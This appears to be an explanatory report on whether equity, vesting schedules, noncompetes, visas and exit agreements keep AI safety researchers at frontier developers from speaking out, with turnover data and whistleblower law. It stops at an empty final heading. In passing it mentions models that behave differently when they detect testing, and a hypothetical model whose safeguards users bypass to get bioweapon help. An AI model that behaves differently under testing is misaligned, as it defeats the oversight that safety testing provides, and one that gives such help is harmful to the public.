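# Why AI safety researchers stay or leave, and whether ties to an employer keep them from speaking out

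## What ties researchers to an employer, and how that could affect speaking out

Safety researchers at AI companies work mainly to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI models. Some test whether a model can be persuaded to help with a weapon or a cyberattack before the public can use it. Others study whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, or write the risk assessments that managers read before a release. Many work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These employers pay well, partly in stock that employees lose if they leave too early. Some researchers have signed agreements that limit what they may say after they leave, and some need a sponsoring employer to stay in the country. These ties could lead researchers to keep quiet about dangers they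 see.

If safety researchers stay silent, few people outside their companies could supply the information they hold. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies had substantial private information about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Those duties have since grown. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for lab staff, explains that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. But the developers write these summaries themselves, so a regulator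 may have to rely on someone who saw the tests to learn whether a summary leaves out the worst result.

In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) attribute gaps in governments' knowledge of AI to the speed of progress, the opacity of the models and the scarcity of technical staff in government agencies. Engineers, contractors and outside testers see much of the same material as safety researchers, but safety researchers are the ones whose job is to look for danger. Most figures on staff turnover do not separate safety researchers from other technical staff.

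### The ties

Lock-in means any condition under which an employee loses something by leaving. Pay is the most obvious one, and at frontier developers a large part of it is stock. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. Granted stock vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule. New employees usually face a vesting cliff, an initial period during which nothing vests, and anyone who leaves normally forfeits their unvested stock.

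Vested stock is safer, though a company may reserve the right to take it back or cancel it, which is called a clawback. It can also be hard to turn into money. Staff of a private company often have to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they may sell vested shares. After a stock market listing, insiders commonly face a share lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. (A share lock-up is not lock-in, since a person can resign during one and keep the shares, but it does give people a reason to stay on good terms with the company.)

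Contracts and visas can also tie researchers to an employer. An exit agreement sets the terms of someone's departure and may include a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company. A noncompete bars someone from working for a rival for some time after leaving. Under garden leave, the employer keeps paying them during that time. A work visa ties a researcher's right to live in a country to a sponsoring employer, so a researcher who loses the job must find another sponsor or leave the country.

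Attachment to the work is harder to value in money. Many safety researchers think the problem is important and want careful people working on it where the strongest models are. A departing researcher described Anthropic's staff as racing in the belief that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). To someone who believes this, resigning looks like abandoning the work, and criticising the company in public may seem to help a less responsible rival.

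### Four ways of speaking out

"Speaking out" can refer to four acts that carry different risks and convey different information, though discussions often conflate them. An example in LawAI's explainer *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* helps distinguish them. A company's internal tests show that its model gives very effective help with making a bioweapon once a user bypasses its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and a researcher who worked on the tests thinks this is wrong.

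A researcher can raise a concern internally with her manager, the board or an anonymous channel. In safety work, it is hard to tell where whistleblowing begins, because producing unwelcome findings is the job. Ganz and Koch call speech that is part of someone's job "duty speech" and note that American states do not protect it consistently, so an employer can argue that she was only doing her work and was not a whistleblower. Most known cases still start inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, reviewed cases from AI and the wider technology industry and found that people usually went outside after the internal route had failed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that good internal channels could also benefit companies by making staff less likely to take their fears and documents elsewhere.

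SB 53 allows California employees who are responsible for managing risk to report evidence of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. It forbids employers to dismiss or demote them, take away their stock or otherwise harm them for doing so. But employees may not know that such a route exists. Wilson and colleagues quote a survey response from an AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

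A researcher who leaks test results to a journalist has little legal protection. The recipients that Kodama and Chen list under SB 53 do not include the press, and federal law excuses disclosing trade secrets only when the disclosure is made in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Ganz and Koch want stronger protection almost everywhere else, but they advise American legislators against covering public disclosure, arguing that such protection has no precedent in the country.

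Or she can resign and warn publicly that the companies are moving too fast, without mentioning the bioweapon test. The public then learns that a well-informed person is frightened but not why, and a regulator has little to investigate. Employees can also give general warnings without resigning, so there can be a great deal of public alarm even when nobody discloses particular failures. Nolan reports that two team leaders still at Anthropic publicly backed a departing colleague's warning in September 2026, and that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

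Whistleblowing, strictly defined, is disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. It is internal if the disclosure stays within the company and external if it goes to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. The distinction matters for both law and evidence. *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry* (2020), a survey of 471 employees at nine organisations, found that fear of retaliation was the dominant predictor of external whistleblowing but not of internal whistleblowing. The survey covered the stated intentions of Chinese bank staff, not the decisions of AI researchers, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over. The finding is still a reason to measure different forms of speaking out separately rather than combine them into one total.

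### When silence pays

A simple rule shows how a tie could matter. A person stays silent when the chance of retaliation times the loss exceeds the value they put on speaking:

*p* × *L* > *V*

Here *p* is the added chance of retaliation from speaking out, *L* is what retaliation would cost the person, and *V* is the most they would personally pay for the concern to become public.

An invented researcher has $2 million of unvested stock and sees a 30% chance that the company will dismiss her if she speaks out. Her expected loss is 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. This is more than the $500,000 she values speaking out at, so she says nothing. The table changes her circumstances but keeps the 30% and the $500,000 fixed. All of its figures are made up.

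| Her situation | Loss if the company dismisses her | Expected cost of speaking | What she does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| $2 million unvested | $2.0 million | $600,000 | Stays silent |
| The same, but a rival would replace $1.5 million of the stock | $0.5 million | $150,000 | Speaks |
| $1 million has vested, $1 million has not | $1.0 million | $300,000 | Speaks |
| $1 million unvested, plus a year's unpaid noncompete | $1.8 million | $540,000 | Stays silent |
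| $1 million unvested, plus a year's garden leave on half pay | $1.4 million | $420,000 | Speaks |
| $1 million unvested, plus a visa that depends on the job | $2.0 million | $600,000 | Stays silent |

She would lose half as much by speaking out after the vesting date. If that date is three months away, she does better to wait, provided that the warning keeps its value. A warning about a culture of cutting corners would probably keep it. But a warning about a model due for release next week might be worth only $100,000 to her by then, less than the $300,000 that speaking out would still cost her, so if she planned to speak later, she would end up never speaking. Regular new grants have a similar effect because they always give her another vesting date to wait for.

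For the noncompete row, suppose that she could otherwise start a job paying $800,000 a year, and that the ban costs her one year of that salary. Garden leave pay replaces half of it. For the visa, suppose that she has a one in three chance of not finding a new sponsor in time, and that she would pay $3 million to avoid leaving the country, where she has a home and her spouse has a career. That adds $1 million to her expected loss. Two colleagues with the same stock, evidence and conscience can therefore make opposite decisions because one is a citizen and the other needs a visa.

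The rule treats a 30% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to losing $600,000 for certain. Most people whose savings are largely in that stock would consider the gamble worse, so it probably deters them more than the calculation suggests. Retaliation may also be mild and probable instead of drastic and rare. Another employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A 70% chance of losing $200,000 in promotions and new grants has an expected cost of $140,000, and this kind of retaliation would be much harder to prove in court. Speaking out can also have career and social consequences, which Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos examined alongside financial ones in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, tracing up to 1,168 people who had sued firms accused of defrauding the American government.

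Employers partly choose how likely retaliation is. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a theoretical paper, models an official who relies on tips from a monitor, whom the suspect can credibly threaten to punish if the official intervenes. An official who responds too readily to tips reveals that someone reported, which helps the wrongdoer target the threat, and the tips stop. The same logic seems to fit safety teams well. If six people saw a test result and a regulator asks about it the next week, the company has a short list of suspects. An employer also never has to carry out a threat that works, so a shortage of known retaliation cases is poor evidence that staff have nothing to fear.

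The other side of the inequality, *V*, depends on why a person would speak. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares several competing psychological accounts of the motive and finds that the best policy depends on which is right. A researcher who wants a clear conscience may value speaking even if nobody listens, while one who wants the danger fixed will value it very little if the regulator lacks the staff to understand the report. Ganz and Koch call the expectation that nothing will happen the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. If they are right, *V* is often close to zero, and releasing people from their stock would lead fewer of them to speak out than the size of the sums suggests.

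### Stock, jobs and people who have already left

Employees who resign forfeit their unvested stock whether or not they then denounce the company. Unvested stock can therefore discourage them from leaving, but it discourages speaking out only among those who mean to stay, because they risk losing stock they would otherwise have kept. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his stock there would have vested. He lost that stock by resigning, and the public warning he gave when he left did not add to the loss.

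Unlike the loss of unvested stock, a threat to vested stock can deter people from speaking out even after they leave. LawAI recounts how OpenAI made departing staff choose between broad non-disparagement terms and the equity they had already earned, for which the company apologised after the practice became public in 2024. A former employee with $5 million of vested stock who sees a 10% chance of losing it faces an expected cost of $500,000 for a critical blog post. For this reason, *A Right to Warn* asked companies to promise not to interfere with "any vested economic benefit" over criticism about risk. Even without such a threat, holders of vested stock have a reason to hold back, because a damaging disclosure could lower the price of their own and their friends' shares. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that a rising company valuation may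 act as a collective reward and so encourage employees to censor themselves.

Losing a job may cost an AI safety researcher little in wages. Frontier developers compete hard for a small pool of people, and many researchers could expect a comparable salary elsewhere within weeks. Economists use the term "outside option" for the best position a worker could get after leaving. When that position is nearly as good as the present job, dismissal hurts mainly through the stock, the visa or the noncompete. A generous rival may even replace forfeited stock, as in the second row of the table. By contrast, most whistleblowing research covers workers such as nurses and bank clerks, whose wages may be the main thing they stand to lose.

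Good job prospects offer less protection than they seem to for some of the researchers who matter most. Rivals may hesitate to hire even a gifted researcher who has a reputation for leaking. A researcher who thinks every frontier developer is behaving recklessly will place less value on a rival's offer, and the jobs she would accept, at a university, a non-profit or a government institute, generally pay much less.

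### Four predictions

The decision rule would lead us to expect lock-in to keep people from speaking out. If it does, researchers with more unvested stock, a noncompete or a visa should report less than colleagues who know the same things, and the gap should be widest for leaks and reports to regulators, where the risk is greatest. Reporting should also rise when a tie loosens, for example when a court strikes down noncompetes, both among people who stay in their jobs and among those who leave.

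The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to expect the opposite in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members or customers of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, people can become less likely to complain. He argued that the Nigerian railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the shippers who cared most about service, and would have complained most, had switched to trucks. Loyalty, in his account, keeps people in an organisation long enough to try complaining. On this view, a researcher who cannot afford to quit has more reason to fight over safety policy from within than one with several job offers, who can simply leave.

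Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave, and later scholars have disagreed about which effect is stronger. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects to recent political science that treats easy exit as the only source of power, and argues that limits on exit help prompt collective action. He writes about citizens and public services. Employers can usually punish complaints more directly than a city can, so his argument probably applies better to internal objections and group letters than to one person's report to a regulator. If it does apply, current staff should complain more where leaving is hard, then complain less and resign more when leaving becomes easier.

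Lock-in may instead delay disclosures without much changing how many people eventually speak out. Disclosures would then cluster just after vesting dates, tender offers, the end of a share lock-up, or resignation. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years to test this, because a survey of current staff can't distinguish those who will speak later from those who never will. Even a cluster of disclosures after vesting dates wouldn't show that stock caused the delay, since people also tend to resign after vesting, and former staff may speak more freely for reasons unrelated to stock.

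Another possibility is that stock has no effect, and people who hold a lot of it simply see the company differently. Someone who thinks the company is responsible and likely to succeed will be happier to take pay in its shares and stay until they vest. Someone who thinks it is dangerous may turn down the offer or leave before any shares vest. The big stockholders would then report fewer concerns because they have fewer, and comparing them with their colleagues would make this selection look like an effect of the money. If selection fully explains the link, it should disappear when a study follows the same person as her holdings change. It should also disappear in a natural experiment, which uses a change in law or circumstance outside people's control to estimate cause and effect. A ban on noncompetes is a fairly clean example. A jump in the company's valuation is less clean, because the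 news that raises the value of everyone's unvested stock overnight may also make the staff more optimistic about the company.

Several of these could be true together. Lock-in might push a researcher to argue more forcefully with her manager but keep her from going to the Attorney General. In that case, Hirschman would be right about internal complaints, and the decision rule would be right about external reports. Because outsiders rarely see internal complaints, they would have trouble using the public record to tell a company where staff fight hard over safety in private from one where nobody dares to object.

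## Counts of who leaves, and the reasons they give

Many people leave frontier developers within two years of joining, so the ties described above don't keep everyone there. Less is known about how many leave, and even less about how many of them worked on safety. The main figures come from SignalFire and Zeki Data, two firms that track careers through public information. SignalFire's retention figures cover whole companies and Zeki's cover research and engineering staff, so neither set of figures separates out safety researchers.

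### Who is still there after two years

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) looked at people who had joined each company at least two years earlier and found that 80% had stayed through their second year at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady pace, yearly losses would be about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), put yearly attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. But that figure includes people with a decade in the job, who tend to leave less often than new arrivals, so attrition at the AI companies may be closer to normal than it looks.

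SignalFire relied on what people write about themselves on LinkedIn. It left out xAI because the company was too new. It counted all of Meta's staff, including recruiters and advertising sales staff, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate is also based on few people. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the group joined between 2021 and early 2023, and Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* says Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. In a group of about a hundred, two more resignations would have brought Anthropic level with DeepMind. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too wide for a couple of individual decisions to explain, but Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that small headcounts and short histories make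 retention at both companies difficult to assess.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. The firm didn't publish the number of moves behind either ratio, and part of the imbalance probably comes from the companies' different sizes. Pasricha gives OpenAI 770 employees and Anthropic 300 in late 2023. If the companies kept roughly those proportions, and eight people moved to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI, a person at OpenAI was only about three times as likely to switch as a person at Anthropic.

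### Hires for every leaver

Zeki Data, a British data company, has newer figures, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki's analysis tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information that Zeki compiled in August 2026. It leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may undercount the rest.

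Zeki measured how many people each company hired for each one who left. In 2025 the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to about 2 to 1 by summer 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A columnist at Fortune (2026) remembered a time when DeepMind bragged that nobody ever left. SignalFire's 78% covers people who joined during or soon after that time, so it is weak evidence about DeepMind now.

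Anthropic's 22 to 1 ratio of hires to departures depends as much on hiring as on leaving, so it doesn't mean that almost nobody leaves. If two companies each start the year with 1,000 staff and lose 100, but one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1.

Getting from the ratio to a turnover rate requires the growth in headcount. Let *N* be the headcount at the start of the year, *H* the number of hires, *E* the number of exits, *R* the ratio *H*/*E*, and *g* the year's growth as a fraction of *N*. Growth is hires minus exits:

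*gN* = *H* − *E* = (*R* − 1)*E*

so exits as a share of starting headcount are

*E*/*N* = *g*/(*R* − 1)

Zeki puts growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Nolan gives no growth figure for Meta. The table applies the formula, and its last column divides exits by the average of the starting and final headcounts. This is fairer to a company that more than doubles in a year, because many of the people who leave joined during that year.

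| Company and period of the ratio | Yearly growth | Hires per leaver | Leavers per 100 staff at the start | Leavers per 100 average staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 152% | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 97% | 5.7 | 21 | 14 |
| DeepMind, spring 2023 | 27% | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepMind, summer 2026 | 27% | 2 | 27 | 24 |

These numbers are rough because the growth rates are averages over the years since 2022, while the ratios cover a single year or quarter. In the DeepMind rows, the same average growth rate of 27% gives an exit rate of 2% or 27%, depending on which quarter's ratio goes into the formula, and DeepMind's actual growth in either quarter may have been quite different from that average.

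The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are less sensitive to assumed staff growth. If Anthropic's research staff doubled in 2025, it lost about 5 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and if the staff tripled, it lost about 10. OpenAI lost about 11 per 100 if its staff grew by 50%, and about 32 if it grew by 150%. OpenAI's exit rate is higher than Anthropic's anywhere in these ranges.

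SignalFire's hiring ratios are much lower than Zeki's. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives them as 2.68 engineers hired per leaver at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. The two firms can't be describing the same people. If Anthropic grew by 152%, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that it lost about 90 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. That is very hard to reconcile with the company keeping 80% of its early recruits for two years.

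Job titles may explain some of the difference. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) counts people with standard engineering titles and drops ambiguous ones. Zeki includes research scientists and "members of technical staff", a catch-all title that OpenAI and Anthropic give to much of their technical workforce. Both firms rank Anthropic first for retention, then OpenAI, then Meta, then Google or its AI lab. So Anthropic probably loses a smaller share of its technical staff than OpenAI, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

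A low exit rate is also compatible with strong lock-in, since Anthropic's stock rose steeply in value over these years.

### Counts of safety staff

The best-known count of safety departures is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, he said, only about 16 remained. Goldman names ten people who had left, including the cofounders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman and the researcher Jan Leike.

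Ordinary turnover would not produce a loss that large. SignalFire's figure for OpenAI implies turnover of 18% a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, while Kokotajlo's count implies a loss of about 14.

The estimate has weaknesses. Kokotajlo decided who belonged to the group, he was a critic of the company, and he had left before many of the others did. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but did not offer a different number. Fortune (2024) reported two months later that around half of the safety-focused staff had gone, but it was probably repeating his count. The year was also exceptional because it followed the board's dismissal and reinstatement of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, when three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The departures that followed are a poor guide to what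 safety staff do in a calmer year or at another company.

Newer figures give the number of safety staff at one moment and don't track who left. They also vary widely with the definition of safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at DeepMind, out of roughly 600 in the field. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, said in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He included the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for model behaviour and carry out investigations.

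The figure of 15 safety staff at OpenAI covers a narrower group than the figure of 200, so the difference does not reflect thirteenfold growth in a year. The 15 is close to the 16 people Kokotajlo said were left. His starting figure of 30 also has some support, since *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* had earlier counted about 30 alignment researchers there, along with 100 people working on making models more capable. Fourteen departures would look unremarkable in a staff of 200, at 7%, but they were nearly half of the narrower group of 30.

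The widest count comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called the count "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that it leaves "safety role" undefined. If the true number is close to this, a few dozen resignations could remove much of the safety expertise at the leading companies without noticeably changing turnover among their technical staff.

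### Closed teams and moves to rivals

OpenAI has closed three teams that worked to prepare for more powerful AI. The Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, was looking for ways to control systems far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and disbanded the AGI Readiness team later that year. The third team, Mission Alignment, worked to keep the company's development practices in line with its stated mission. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that this team had seven people and that its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI.

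When a team closes, its members may stay at the company and its work may continue. Goldman reports that some of the remaining AGI safety staff moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects, and Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Kolter is a director of the company, but Goldman's source for the staff moves was Kokotajlo, a critic of its management.

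Closing a team can also cause departures. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021, testified in the same case that she left in 2024 after the company disbanded AGI Readiness, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. At Superalignment, the leaders resigned before the closure. Someone who loses both her team and her manager gives up less by resigning, since the work that kept her there may already be gone. An employer can therefore unintentionally remove the attachment to the work described earlier.

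The safety researchers Schulman and Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Andrea Vallone did the same in January 2026. Sutskever founded his own company. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety has attracted some of its recruits. These moves are evidence that a sought-after safety researcher can leave one frontier developer and carry on with similar work. But many people who leave don't become independent, because a researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic has a new grant of unvested stock and a new employer to stay on good terms with.

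### Reasons people give

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving for several reasons. Rivals such as Meta and Microsoft were making cash-heavy offers, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer pre-IPO stock. Inside Google, morale was sinking and people were frustrated with the company's place in the AI race. A stock grant that makes it expensive to leave Anthropic may therefore also be the reason someone left DeepMind.

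Pay doesn't fully explain why people stay or leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he would not match Meta's highest offers and that employees were staying anyway. He had an interest in saying so, but SignalFire's hiring ratios also put Anthropic ahead of Meta. SignalFire attributes this to autonomy, open debate and flexible working at Anthropic, and to the popularity of its Claude models among developers. This is mostly the firm's interpretation, because its career data cover where people went but not their reasons.

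Some staff at both DeepMind and OpenAI have described a shift from research to products. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were entering a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Campbell testified to a similar shift at OpenAI, and Leike said on leaving that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Most researchers object to this shift because they want interesting work, but safety researchers can also object that it is dangerous, because a company in a hurry to ship has less time for tests that might delay a release.

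Limits on publishing matter to both groups too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and that researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that the lab's hiring position worsened over the same period, but rivals were also raising their offers, so the timing is weak evidence that the publishing limits were the cause. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

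These limits matter for speaking out because a published paper lets a researcher warn the public about a danger with the employer's permission and at almost no personal risk. A researcher who loses that option has only the routes described earlier, most of which are riskier.

Safety staff who leave often describe a loss of trust. Kokotajlo thought that his colleagues were "individually giving up" as the company marginalised people who worked on AGI safety, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He had started to think about leaving before the boardroom crisis of November 2023, but stayed until April 2024, when he left in protest. He later wished he had gone sooner.

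Interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, published by New York Magazine in October 2026, show more varied reasons for leaving. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company. According to the newsletter, most had known about the dangers when they joined but later became less confident in the companies and the people running them.

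It is hard to know how typical such accounts are. Journalists look for people with something dramatic to say, which favours critics. Non-disparagement agreements have the opposite effect because they silence some of the people with the harshest complaints. Researchers may also hide their real reasons, citing principles when they left for a better-paid job or saying only that it was time for a change when they left on principle.

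### What public profiles miss

Many of the profiles behind the large datasets don't show whether someone works on safety, so they can't settle the matter. A "member of technical staff" may be testing a model for dangerous abilities or making it faster. News coverage also blurs the distinction. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, a list of researchers who resigned with public warnings, begins with Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. According to 不懂经, his job was to make AI more capable and autonomous. A count of safety resignations based on news reports would probably include him, but one based on job descriptions would not.

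Counting departures from a paper's author list avoids relying on vague job titles. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, names 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 have since left the lab. Meta's paper on Llama, its family of language models, has 14 authors, and TechRepublic reports that only three were still at the company. The same method would work for each company's safety papers, though it would miss staff who never publish, including many who do confidential testing before a release.

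Transfers inside a company are also easy to miss, because people who change teams still count as retained. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors within about a year, some of them to Gemini, its main family of AI models. A company could likewise move every safety researcher to product work without lowering its retention rate.

Profiles rarely distinguish a resignation from a dismissal. Meta laid off more than 20,000 people in late 2022 and 2023, which must account for part of its low two-year retention. The difference matters more for safety staff, because dismissal can be a form of retaliation. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The order of events doesn't establish why the company fired her, but a profile would show only the date her job ended.

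Even the departure date on a profile can be wrong. Google DeepMind reportedly pays some departing employees their normal salary for six to twelve months while a noncompete keeps them from joining a rival, and they may still list DeepMind as their employer during that time. Profiles also don't show why people leave, so a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for the stock looks the same as one who moves because she no longer trusts her managers.

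## Pay, equity and exit agreements at the main developers

Career profiles can't show how much stock people gave up by leaving, or what they signed when they left. Anthropic's prospectus, published before the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, contains some of this information. For OpenAI, the best evidence is a set of contracts that former employees gave to journalists in 2024.

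### How pay divides

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts the stock portion at about $1.1 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total. The rest includes salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

The two-thirds figure probably understates the role of stock because it appears to leave out most restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that an employee receives after meeting set conditions. One condition at Anthropic was that the company list on the stock market. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the company would have recorded $2.9 billion in RSU costs if it had listed by the end of June. Accounting costs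 also mostly reflect what stock was worth when the company granted it, and Anthropic's shares have risen steeply since.

Advertised salaries are the clearest current figures on pay for technical staff. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic offers base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for "staff" software engineers, a senior grade. The company's British accounts are older but also cover equity. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that the British arm had 43 employees in 2024 and spent £12.3 million on wages and £9.6 million on share-based pay. That is about £286,000 in wages and £223,000 in share-based pay per employee. None of these figures is specific to safety researchers.

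Cash bonuses seem to matter little at Anthropic, at least near the top. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists no cash bonus in its breakdown of 2025 pay for the chief executive, the president and the chief financial officer. OpenAI employees often get most of their expected pay as equity, according to Vox. Junior staff at these companies can also depend heavily on stock. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that a 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative job paying $140,000 to $190,000 described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

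### When the stock vests

Anthropic has paid its staff in RSUs and in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Jacob Coxon, who resigned before any of his stock vested, told Mills that new employees had to stay six months to reach their first vesting date. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, joined in 2024 and had to wait a year for the first quarter of his options to vest. The rest vest monthly over the following three years. Anthropic may have shortened the initial wait since then, or may give executives different terms.

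OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it for new staff that December, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google and Meta have generally let new hires' stock vest monthly or quarterly from the start, with more of Google's vesting in the early years. Without a cliff, a researcher who sees something alarming in her fourth month can resign and keep the stock that has vested, but she still loses the rest, which is usually most of the grant.

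When Anthropic listed, staff had not met the service condition on 1.03 billion RSUs, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). Those were worth about $85 billion at the offer price of $83. Option holders also had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September. The Business Times reports that about $73 billion of that had vested, which leaves $46 billion unvested. The RSUs and unvested option gains together come to roughly $130 billion, or about $25 million per employee. This average is a poor guide to a typical researcher's holdings because a few people have enormous grants. Rao alone had about 8.2 million unvested options at the end of 2025.

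### Selling shares before a listing

A private company decides who may take part in its tender offers and how much each person may sell. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years' service, who could each sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Staff with less service could not sell even vested stock. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a much larger tender offer, worth $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* reports that employees offered fewer shares than buyers wanted because the employees preferred to keep them. The November offer price was more than three times as high.

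OpenAI had held three tender rounds by June 2024. Staff had few other ways to sell their equity, because the company does not recognise transfers that break its restrictions and warns would-be buyers of this. In at least two of the rounds, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees only $2 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Former employees also typically sold months later than current employees. Anyone who had gone to a competitor had to sell through a separate private transaction.

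OpenAI said it treated competitors' staff differently because it was legally required to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that information had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. This is a plausible reason for keeping a rival's employees out of the same offer, but it doesn't explain the lower limit on sales by people who had left for a university or for no job. These limits meant that even vested equity gave staff a reason to stay, since someone with $10 million of it could sell it all in one round as an employee but only a fifth of it after resigning.

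### OpenAI's exit agreement

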